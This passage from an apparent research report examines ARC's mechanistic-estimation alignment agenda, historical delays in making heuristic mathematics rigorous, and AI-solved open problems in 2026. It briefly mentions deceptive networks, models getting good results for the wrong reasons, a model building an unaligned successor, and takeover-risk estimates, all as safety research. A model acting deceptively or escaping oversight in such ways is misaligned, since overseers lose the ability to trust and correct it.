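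Entrants who sampled had better ways to use the network's structure. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so entrants could handle the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently chose the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Another team used cumulant propagation to correct its samples and cut its error by a factor of 2.4. The survey does not cover the best scores, because the teams that achieved them had published nothing.

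This is evidence that good mechanistic estimators can be hard to find even for untrained networks of the simplest kind, which have no learned structure to explain. The contest offered prize money, and one entrant counted 1,405 graded submissions. The results don't refute the matching sampling principle, however, because it requires only that a good mechanistic estimator exists.

### Products of random factors

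ARC has also matched sampling on problems where the quantity to average is a product of random factors, F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · ... · F(cₖ, x). In the first such problem it solved, x is a random direction in n dimensions and v₁, ..., vₖ are random vectors. The task is to estimate the probability that x has a non-negative dot product with all of them. This is close to the storage problem for perceptrons. If x is a list of weights and each vector is a pattern, the answer is the fraction of possible weights that store every pattern.

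Presuming independence gives 2⁻ᵏ, because each condition holds with probability 1/2. *Competing with sampling* describes a way to improve on this. The method starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies it by a function that is 1 where the first condition holds and 0 elsewhere. It then replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree, and repeats both steps for each remaining condition. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial, which is easy to calculate exactly. If the polynomials have degree zero, they are constants, and the estimate is still 2⁻ᵏ. Polynomials of higher degree include information about how the conditions overlap, and a larger computing budget allows a higher degree.

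*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to counting the solutions of random logical formulas and to the permanents of random matrices. ARC's earlier attempt to merge arguments by regression had difficulty with two problems, one of which was the permanent. The new method does not solve the problem of merging arguments, because it has none to merge. Like the random networks, these systems have no learned parameters, so they do not test whether an estimator can use an explanation.

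### Trained networks

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

There is little evidence on learned weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights have changed. They note that another group trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in a similar way in 2022, by tracking means and covariances. On language models with one to four layers, ARC's methods for estimating rare outputs from a model's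 internals did better than plain sampling, but worse than sampling that concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the rare output.

ARC's first serious theoretical attempt concerned a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the second set of weights. Cumulant propagation fails here because it drops the high-order cumulants, which the trained weights can make the largest. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and uses π to list the coefficients. G must then add up an infinite series built from them. In November 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, and it was looking for a faster way to handle other cases.

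By June 2026 ARC's research plan had five parts. Winer describes progress on them very unevenly:

| Part of the plan | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Found for several random systems |
| Detecting structure during training and turning it into π | No non-trivial problem fully understood |
| Handling real-world inputs | Specific technical questions, barely started |
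| A precise definition of the behaviour to train for | Little recent work |
| Detecting when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons (optional) | No exact conjecture, mostly on hold |

If the first four parts worked, a developer could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without ever seeing it do so, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

The second part of the plan is the weakest, since nobody has settled what π should look like. Winer's best guess is that it should be a compressed description of the network. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go only by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights exactly. But that program takes as long to run as the original training did. Winer suggests that π might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker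 to run. He adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, assessed its two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less than 50 percent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

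### Facts about the world

Matolcsi had worried that if ARC took some patterns in the data as given, nothing would stop it from taking the model's good behaviour as given too. An ARC researcher had already conceded that no realistic use of the theory could avoid this problem. In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC gave a fuller answer in a comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

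The comment confirms that ARC used to have a severe form of the problem. In 2025 it expected to treat even some logical facts as given, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If that needed no explanation, it was hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should need one. ARC now holds that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would accept only facts about where the data come from as given.

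ARC also has a new answer to Matolcsi's question of how an explanation of limited length could cover everything that matters. The explanation now has to describe only the structure that training put into the network. The estimator handles the remaining details by calculation, and it covers more of them when it has more computing time.

ARC would prefer simple facts to complicated ones, to keep good behaviour off the list of given facts. For example, it takes very few parameters to record that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts about the data should not adopt it. Winer also argues for treating data and models differently because training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world to do so. Sampling is therefore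 safe for learning about the data. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically, which gives a smaller error than running the same samples through the model.

This draws a clear line where there was none, but it does not settle Matolcsi's worry. The comment acknowledges that separating "learning about the data" from "testing the model" still takes real work, and that ARC must still choose which facts about the data to include. ARC has not tested its idea of preferring simple facts. It plans to do so only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and it has not yet explained a network that has learned anything substantial. There is also still no formal language for explanations, as Matolcsi complained. ARC does not claim to solve another case he raised,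 in which a model builds a second AI system to do its work. The comment agrees that even an aligned model might fail to align the system it builds.

### A formal test for "mechanistic"

Because sampling already meets the first two conditions of the matching sampling principle, nobody can prove or refute the principle without a definition of "mechanistic". In 2026 ARC looked for a way to proceed without one. If there were always a mechanistic estimator that did strictly better than sampling, researchers could search for any estimator that did strictly better and hope to find mechanistic ones. They could also give the search to AI systems, which are much better at exact problems than at vague ones.

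Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe the test they chose. An estimator passes if its cumulative squared error is finite. Roughly, this means adding up its squared errors as its computing budget grows. Sampling fails because its mean squared error after N samples is V/N, and the sum

V + V/2 + V/3 + V/4 + ...

grows without limit. It grows very slowly, reaching only about 14V after a million terms, so an estimator can pass by being only slightly better than sampling. The required speedup is logarithmic.

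ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always passes, and it found several that do. One estimates the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Another calculates sums of products of entries from random tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. A third finds the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, and it works in the worst case, not only for random operations.

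After about six months, when ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration between the two organisations. ARC checked it in Lean and announced it on 4 December 2026. In the counterexample, each input follows a path through many layers of random maps, and the output is +1 or −1 depending on where the path ends. Once two paths meet under the same maps, they stay together, so an algorithm that stores some stretches of path in advance can find where most inputs end up in far fewer rounds of look-ups than there are layers.

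Strictly, this disproves only a version of the conjecture in which an estimator is measured by how many times it looks up a value. The main conjecture uses computing time instead, and refuting it may require an unproved assumption about which problems are hard for computers. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false. They understand the counterexample well enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole in the wording.

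Besides the counterexample, which showed that some problems have no estimator that passes, the test had a separate weakness: some estimators pass that ARC would not accept. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often pass. They are not mechanistic, because they still rely on the assumption that the inputs they skip behave like the ones they try. ARC still sometimes gives the test to AI systems as a rough guide, but it no longer prioritizes this line of research.

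Hilton and colleagues call the counterexample a setback for the hope of finding any simple formal substitute for "mechanistic", but only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle or ARC's plans as a whole. They are judging their own programme, but logic supports their view of the principle. The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, and a mechanistic estimator may still do that on a problem where nothing beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. The counterexample is a bigger problem for ARC's methods, because ARC still cannot state its central conjecture in a form that a computer could check, although AI systems have become very good at proving and refuting such statements.

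The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call this a "strategic mistake" that they could have recognised at the time, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a well-defined problem. Since the counterexample, ARC has put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

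## Delays, success rates and signs of tractability across the cases

The table below groups the historical cases by the three senses of formalization. It leaves out ARC's project because the other cases might help to judge that project's prospects. Where the case is a kind of reasoning, the first date is the year someone asked for a theory of it.

| Sense | Case | Argument | Formalized | Delay in years | Outcome |
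|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Rational curves on the quintic | 1991 | 1996 | 5 | Vindicated |
| Conclusion | Fundamental Theorem for surfaces | 1904 | 1910 | 6 | Vindicated |
| Conclusion | Lowest cost of a random assignment | 1985 | 2001 | 16 | Vindicated |
| Conclusion | Genus-1 curves on the quintic | 1993 | 2009 | 16 | Vindicated |
| Conclusion | Parisi's formula | 1979 | 2006 | 27 | Vindicated |
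| Conclusion | Severi's claim about zero-cycles | 1934 | 1968 | 34 | Refuted |
| Conclusion | Capacity of the binary perceptron | 1989 | 2026 | 37 | Vindicated |
| Conclusion | De Almeida–Thouless line | 1978 | 2026 | 48 | Vindicated |
| Conclusion | Primes in short intervals | 1936 | 1985 | 49 | Refuted |
| Conclusion | M(x) exceeds √x somewhere | 1931 | 1985 | 54 | Vindicated |
| Conclusion | M(x) stays below x^{1/2+ε} | 1931 | 2026 | 95 | Vindicated |
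| Conclusion | Largest prime gaps | 1936 | open | 90 so far | Stalled |
| Conclusion | Count of twin primes | 1923 | open | 103 so far | Partly formalized |
| Method | Path integral for one particle | 1948 | 1964 | 16 | Vindicated |
| Method | Delta function | 1927 | 1945 | 18 | Vindicated |
| Method | Pure Yang–Mills theory | 1954 | 2026 | 72 | Partly formalized |
| Method | Calculus | 1670s | 1820s onwards | about 150 | Vindicated |
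| Method | Boltzmann's equation | 1872 | 2024 | 152 | Vindicated after correction |
| Method | Replica method | 1975 | open | 51 so far | Stalled |
| Reasoning | Computation | 1928 | 1936 | 8 | Definition accepted |
| Reasoning | Probability | 1900 | 1933 | 33 | Definition accepted |
| Reasoning | Proof | 1666 | 1879 | 213 | Definition accepted |
| Reasoning | Uncertainty about mathematics | 1950 | 2016 | 66 | Partly formalized |
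| Reasoning | Default reasoning | 1969 | open | 57 so far | Partly formalized |
| Reasoning | Induction | 1950 | open | 76 so far | Open |

Mathematicians have settled 11 of the 13 conclusions, after a median of 34 years. Including the two that are still open, after 90 and 103 years, raises the median to 37. The five methods that theorems now support took a median of 72 years. Conclusions were probably settled sooner because a proof can use any method. But the delays range from 5 to 95 years for settled conclusions and from 16 to 152 for methods, so knowing whether a new case concerns a conclusion or a method hardly narrows the forecast.

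Nine of the 11 settled conclusions were true, but that 82 percent does not estimate how often heuristic arguments succeed, because the 25 cases in the table were chosen for being famous or illustrative. Estimating a success rate requires a reference class, a set of past cases picked by a rule that ignores how they turned out.

Four of the longer delays ended in 2026, all with help from AI: those for the bound on M(x), the de Almeida–Thouless line, the perceptron's capacity and the existence of Yang–Mills theory. The median delay for settled conclusions rose from about 22 years at the end of 2025 to 34 because AI systems helped to finish problems that had been open for a long time. The increase is therefore a result of faster progress.

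### Missing cases

Any list of remembered cases favours successes. Suppose that 60 percent of heuristic conclusions are true, and that people remember one in ten of the true ones and one in a hundred of the false ones. Then about 94 percent of the remembered conclusions are true. False conclusions easily go unrecorded, because a physicist whose replica formula disagrees with a simulation has little reason to publish it. AI's early results in mathematics had the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) quoted Tao's description of them as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

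True results can also be lost. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem that exists only as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. Bessis was leaving mathematics to run a machine-learning company and hoped someone else would write out the theory. Nobody had a reason to, because Bessis had already claimed the result. Jaffe and Quinn had feared this would happen.

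Unfinished cases cause a different distortion, because they have no delay yet. Suppose mathematicians prove one conjecture after 10 years and another after 40, while two more are still open after 20 and 60 years. The finished cases average 25 years. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, from medical statistics, also includes each unfinished case for as long as it has been open. After 10 years, 3/4 of the conjectures are still open. Only two can be tracked for at least 40 years, and one of them is proved at 40, so the estimated share still open drops to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. This is the first time the share falls below half, so the estimated median delay is 40 years.

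### How long conjectures stay open

In Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, applied this estimator to real conjectures. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. On that curve, a conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in any given year, however old it is. About 6 percent are resolved within 10 years and 26 percent within 50.

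Bergal warns of biases in both directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes delays look shorter, but they may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which makes delays look longer. Few data points are available for long delays. The curve shows only when conjectures were resolved, not how many were true or had a heuristic argument behind them.

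Less famous problems are solved faster. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed problems of widely varying difficulty, and the standard list contains 1,179 of them, according to Scientific American. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 moved from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. That is 9 percent of the list in 20 months, when a half-life of 117 years would predict 1 percent. Some of the 111 had older solutions that were rediscovered, so the rate of new proofs was lower. Even so, the half-life of famous conjectures is a poor guide to ordinary ones.

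### The problems AI settled in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of results and disclosed how many problems its model had attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the 722 papers form 372 groups and that the model was given about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

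The model produced a result on about 9 percent of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions, which is 6 percent of the problems posed. Another 27 percent of the results solve special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate must depend heavily on which problems one poses and how much computing each one gets.

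Counterexamples made up 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent. This share doesn't measure how often open conjectures turn out to be false, because a general argument can also refute a conjecture, some of the problems ask for a better bound rather than a yes or no, and the model may find counterexamples more easily than proofs.

The best-known results of the autumn, some of them from later announcements, make it possible to compare the answers with what experts had expected.

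| Problem | What most experts expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | True | Proved, October |
| L = BPL | True | Proved, October |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | True | Proved, November |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | Proved, November |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | Proved, October |
| Fourier transform needs about n log n steps | True | Refuted, October |
| Multiplying n-digit numbers needs about n log n steps | True | Refuted, October |
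| Unitary synthesis | Impossible | Possible, October |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2 | 9/4, November |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Divided | Disproved, December |

Experts predicted well when they could explain why a statement should hold. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave can concentrate at one point for an instant but then spreads out, so its average over time should be smoother than its worst moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this for waves in two dimensions in 2020. The general conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, which mathematicians settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

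Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates the conjecture of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis to 2009. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The known exponential speedups exploit a hidden pattern in the input, such as a repeating period, which a random input almost never has. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture 17 years after it was made.

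L = BPL means that random choices do not help a program that has very little memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that its truth was never in serious doubt. One reason is that researchers had long known how to replace random bits with pseudorandom ones in many such programs. VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s, means roughly that no circuit of polynomial size can calculate the permanent of a matrix. A small circuit for the permanent would give small circuits for many other problems, so decades of failure to find any of these circuits counted as evidence for the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit's size grows at least like e^{c(log n)^{4/3}} for some c > 0. This is faster than any polynomial but far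 slower than 2ⁿ, the approximate size of the best known circuits.

The two n log n limits had weaker support. The Fourier transform splits a signal of n numbers into frequencies, and the fast method from 1965 takes about n log n steps. Nobody had beaten it in 60 years. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern also proved that an algorithm needs at least (n/2) log₂ n steps if each step combines two earlier results and multiplies only by constants of size at most 1. Each such step can at most double the largest determinant that can be formed from the results so far, and that determinant must grow from 1 to n^{n/2}, the determinant of the Fourier transform. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that use larger constants.

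OpenAI's October algorithm beat n log n only slightly. On 24 November OpenAI found the minimum size for circuits that add and rescale numbers, which is about n√(log n). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof that no such circuit can do better. Circuits this small must use constants that grow with n, by Morgenstern's theorem.

Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that multiplying n-digit numbers takes at least on the order of n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019. A newer algorithm refutes the conjecture by replacing the log n factor with log n raised to a power of roughly 0.9999999999999. For numbers with a billion digits, that would save only about one part in three trillion, even ignoring the algorithm's overhead.

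Both limits rested mainly on a failure to find anything better. So did most experts' mistaken belief that a quantum computer can't carry out every quantum operation efficiently, even if it can consult a suitable table of ordinary bits. This question, known as unitary synthesis, dates from 2007. The Algorithmic Bridge describes a similar case from earlier in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. For 80 years nobody had found an arrangement much better than a grid.

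Experts were too optimistic about algorithms for matrix multiplication. The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it to about 2.37. The true exponent is 9/4, but Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2, although there was no strong argument for it.

Researchers were divided on two of the problems, so there was no consensus to test. The Unique Games Conjecture of 2002 implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Many researchers doubted it, partly because an algorithm from 2010 solved the underlying problem much faster than brute force, but it turned out to be true. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which turned out to be false, claims that any smooth space that can be deformed continuously into the four-dimensional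 sphere can also be deformed into it smoothly. Doubters could cite John Milnor's 1956 discovery that the corresponding claim is false in seven dimensions, while supporters could cite a long series of proposed counterexamples that turned out to be ordinary spheres.

This sample is newer than the historical cases, but it isn't random. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and its model solved the ones within its reach. Aaronson works on the theory of computation, which is why so many of the problems in the table come from that field. Commentators also prefer surprises, so the table probably overstates how often experts are wrong. There is no count of failed attempts for the later announcements. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats such results as proof only that AI can make significant contributions, and describes a benchmark of open problems that mathematicians have sorted by importance. Because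 the problems are listed before they are solved, the benchmark can also show failures.

### Signs that a proof is within reach

An exact target statement ought to help, since a claim can't be proved until someone states it precisely. Boltzmann's equation had no such statement for 86 years, and Lanford's theorem followed 17 years after it got one. The quintic formula was exact from the start and took five years to prove. But Hardy and Littlewood's formula has been exact since 1923 and is still unproved, while Turing defined computation within eight years of a question that had no exact form until he and Church supplied one. Exact statements have probably been more useful since 2026, because an AI system can work on one for as long as someone pays for the computing, and Lean can check the result.

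Independent numerical checks are good evidence that a conclusion is true. The count of cubic curves on the quintic convinced sceptics within months, and simulations helped to expose the error in the first replica formula. But numerical checks can mislead. The Mertens conjecture, which is false, passed every check up to 7.8 billion. Numerical support also reveals little about how hard a proof will be. Few conjectures have better numerical support than the twin prime count, yet it is the oldest open conclusion in the table. Such checks were not possible for the two n log n limits, because no calculation can test whether a faster algorithm exists.

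Solved special cases have a mixed record as guides to the general answer. The two-dimensional theorem correctly suggested the answer for local smoothing. In 2005 Omer Reingold showed how to find a path through any network of two-way links without random choices and with very little memory, which correctly suggested that L = BPL. But Morgenstern's theorem suggested the wrong answer for the Fourier transform. A special case of unitary synthesis was also misleading. In 2023 Alex Lombardi, Fermi Ma and John Wright proved that synthesis is impossible if the computer may consult the table only once, but it is possible with more consultations.

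However, a special case may lack the feature that decides the general one, as φ⁴ theory in two and three dimensions lacked the feature that decides the four-dimensional case. Similarly, the smooth version of the Poincaré conjecture is true in some dimensions other than four and false in others, but someone who looked only at the continuous version, which mathematicians had proved in every dimension by 2003, might have expected the smooth version to hold in dimension four too.

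When an error shows where it came from, a better answer usually follows quickly. Parisi found the correct formula four years after negative entropy cast doubt on the symmetric replica solution, though a proof took another 27 years. The Italian geometers had more trouble with the flaw that Severi found in 1921, and nobody has repaired the flaw that Goodman's "grue" exposed in Carnap's logic. Knowing which assumption failed helps most when there is a natural weaker assumption to try next.

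A steady run of partial theorems looks like the most direct sign of tractability, but it can end at a barrier. The bound on gaps between primes has fallen from 70,000,000 to 186, but the parity barrier still prevents these methods from reaching 2. Multiplication algorithms improved until they reached n log n, which everyone then wrongly took to be the limit. Conversely, mathematicians made little general progress on long-time derivations of Boltzmann's equation for almost fifty years before the proof of 2024.

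The first clear sign that the Riemann hypothesis was tractable came only six weeks before it was resolved. One of the October results proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, whereas earlier work had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis. The history before October contained no such sign. Aaronson makes the same point about old questions in computer science, which now get complete answers without the gradual clues that used to come first.

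All of these signs are easier to recognise after a problem has been solved. To test them properly, someone would have to score a list of open problems on each sign now, then wait to see which problems are solved. The 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed would suit a first attempt, if it published the failures along with the successes.

### Whether AI finds definitions as quickly as proofs

AI has greatly shortened the work of finding and checking proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. In both projects, people had supplied the definitions long before.

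AI systems do invent new objects when a proof needs them. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a new error-correcting code. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, described it to Aaronson as "some crazy recursive construction" unlike the codes people had tried before. But such a code is a tool, so it is good enough if the theorem follows, and anyone can test that by checking the proof.

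Other proofs depended on definitions that people had already made. OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in two ways, one of which uses lasagna modules. These modules assign algebraic data to a four-dimensional space by filling it with surfaces. Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined them in earlier papers as part of a programme to study such spaces (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). The Lean proof follows the other disproof, and Morrison has started a public project to formalize the one that uses lasagna modules.

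When a definition is itself the goal, as with Turing's definition of computation, there is no existing theorem to test it against. There is much less evidence that AI helps with such definitions. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt observed that people develop analogies and philosophies as they work, and that models had not done so. Litt added that this might only be a way of compressing many ideas into a form people can digest. Litt's view of what models could prove is badly out of date, but the autumn's results do not clearly overturn the remark about philosophies, because they answer questions people had already posed. In August, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

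Part of this gap may come from what people ask for and count. Bessis argues that mathematicians reward theorems far more than definitions, although the definitions can contain most of the work. Bessis's example is a theorem about Garside categories, a type of algebraic structure, whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. A benchmark of open problems can measure skill at finding such preliminaries only if a stated problem depends on them.

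AI can still speed up the search for a definition by refuting bad candidates. Six years passed between the first default logics and the Yale shooting problem, and 34 between Severi's claim about zero-cycles and Mumford's refutation. ARC was about to publish a version of one of its conjectures when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to it. But this works only when a bad definition has a consequence that someone can state exactly and show to be false. Solomonoff's predictor can't be ruled out this way, because the theorems about it are true and its flaw is that no computer can run it.

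## What the record implies for alignment research programmes

ARC needs to find definitions as well as prove theorems, and so far AI has clearly sped up only the proofs. ARC's prospects therefore depend on which of the older cases its work most resembles.

### Choosing a reference class

ARC's theorem about wide random networks belongs with the single theorems. The claim was exact, and ARC proved it less than four years after proposing the method. More results of this kind seem likely, because ARC can state the problems clearly and hand them to others. Winer suggests asking one academic to extend the work to transformers, the networks behind language models, and asking others to study Turing machines or systems from condensed matter physics.

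A general theory of explanation would be more like Frege's theory of proof than like another theorem. ARC would have to define "mechanistic" and decide what form the explanation π should take. An estimator for trained networks also needs π, so it depends on the same missing definition.

The definitions of proof and computation succeeded partly because people already agreed on nearly every example. ARC's researchers agree on some examples too. They reject quasi-Monte Carlo methods as non-mechanistic, although these often pass the formal test ARC tried. Winer also offers an informal criterion, which is breaking a system into simple, independent pieces. The pieces must be independent because a network can be deceptive even though a single neuron can't.

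This shared understanding has been hard to pass on. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and volunteered to write public accounts of its plans, but never learned to present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, another senior researcher. The posts Matolcsi eventually wrote were mostly critical, and Hilton (2025) recommended them to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. An ARC researcher considers the plans much clearer now, but ARC still has no definition to show a sceptic, like the one Turing had for Gödel.

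For now, the general theory looks more like induction or default reasoning than like computation, because people agree on some of the answers it should give but not on a rule that produces them. Three of the six theories of reasoning in the historical table ended in an accepted definition, but all six are famous cases, so we can't infer that ARC has a 50 percent chance of reaching one.

The evidence for the matching sampling principle is also of several kinds. Hilton cites cases where the principle seems to work, the absence of any convincing counterexample, and broader philosophical arguments. The absence of counterexamples deserves little weight, since it was also the main support for the two false n log n limits. ARC's positive examples are better evidence, but they mostly concern random systems.

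### What people at ARC and its critics expect

Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC's staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. Christiano's 2026 estimate of about 10 percent is at the bottom of that range. Success would require ARC to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations for estimates that sampling cannot provide. For the overall chance to be 10 percent, each of these three steps must have, on average, about a 46 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. That average is high given that the first step still lacks a definition.

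Matolcsi's own estimate was roughly 0 percent. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another laid the road in New York. He admitted that the figure might sound overconfident. He chose it partly because the stakes are so high that any larger number would have persuaded him to keep working at ARC, a reason unrelated to the evidence.

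Both estimates are hard to use. People who think a plan is hopeless tend to leave, as Matolcsi did, so the staff's estimates omit some of the best-informed pessimists. Christiano's 2022 forecast of significant progress within six months was too optimistic.

A 10 percent chance may still justify the work. Christiano puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He also expects little time for this work. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development.

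### A calculation with a constant yearly chance

The historical delays can at least show which assumptions matter most. Suppose researchers have the same chance of solving a problem every year, and let M be the median delay. The chance that they solve it within t years is then

1 − 2^{−t/M}

If the median time to rigour is 50 years, between the historical medians for conclusions (37 years, counting open cases) and methods (72 years), the chance of success within five years is 7 percent. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the median falls to 5 years and the chance rises to 50 percent.

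Now suppose that someone has to find a definition before anyone can prove the theorem. If the median delay for the definition is 30 years and AI does not shorten it, the chance of having the definition within five years is 11 percent. The chance of having the theorem by then is therefore at most 11 percent, however fast AI finds proofs.

| Assumption | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
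| Theorem, median 50 years | 7% | 13% |
| Theorem, ten times faster | 50% | 75% |
| Definition, median 30 years | 11% | 21% |
| That definition, then a theorem with a median of 5 years | 3% | 10% |
| Both steps ten times faster than 30 and 50 years | 22% | 52% |

The chance of finding a definition within five years depends heavily on the reference class. If the median time is 8 years, as between Hilbert's question and Turing's definition, the chance is 35 percent. If it is 213 years, as between Leibniz and Frege, the chance is under 2 percent. The model is compatible with the estimates of 10 to 20 percent, but also with much higher and much lower ones. Learning whether AI speeds up the search for definitions would be most useful.

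The model leaves out several things that would lower the figures. It assumes that a solution exists. If the chance of that were 80 percent, the 11 percent figure would fall to 9 percent. The historical delays also reflect the work of whole scientific communities, while ARC is a small group (its December 2026 note has nine authors).

Other omissions would raise the estimated chances of success. Progress may build up, so that the yearly chance grows, and AI may keep getting faster. The programme could also succeed partially. One ARC researcher told Matolcsi that the best case for the programme was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. Even Matolcsi thought the work had a decent chance of producing some useful technique by accident.

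### Whether alignment can do without rigour

Physicists got good results from delta functions and renormalisation long before anyone justified them rigorously. In *Why Study Physics?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that informal mathematical reasoning is a distinct skill that neither proof nor the scientific method fully captures. If he is right, alignment researchers could learn and use this skill now, and leave it to others to make the arguments rigorous.

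Wentworth claims that mathematicians eventually made each of his examples rigorous, and that the tools worked in roughly the cases physicists expected. Other cases have gone less well. The obvious way to construct an exact φ⁴ theory in four dimensions fails, and nobody has yet explained why replica calculations work. Still, physicists were right far more often than their lack of proofs would suggest.

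One reader of the essay asked whether this was only because physicists could check their answers. Wentworth replied that there are far too many possible methods for anyone to have found Fourier's by guessing and checking, so the reasoning itself must favour true results. He added that physicists have also succeeded in biology and economics. The reader was not persuaded, arguing that repeated checking could have refined the methods even if it did not produce them. Another reader thought particle physics had become less productive since about 1970, as its theories became harder to test.

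The history mostly supports the first reader. Simulations and negative entropy led Parisi to a better formula, while the late Italian school had no comparable check and went on publishing false results. Wentworth has a point about where ideas come from, but it doesn't help researchers decide which ideas to trust.

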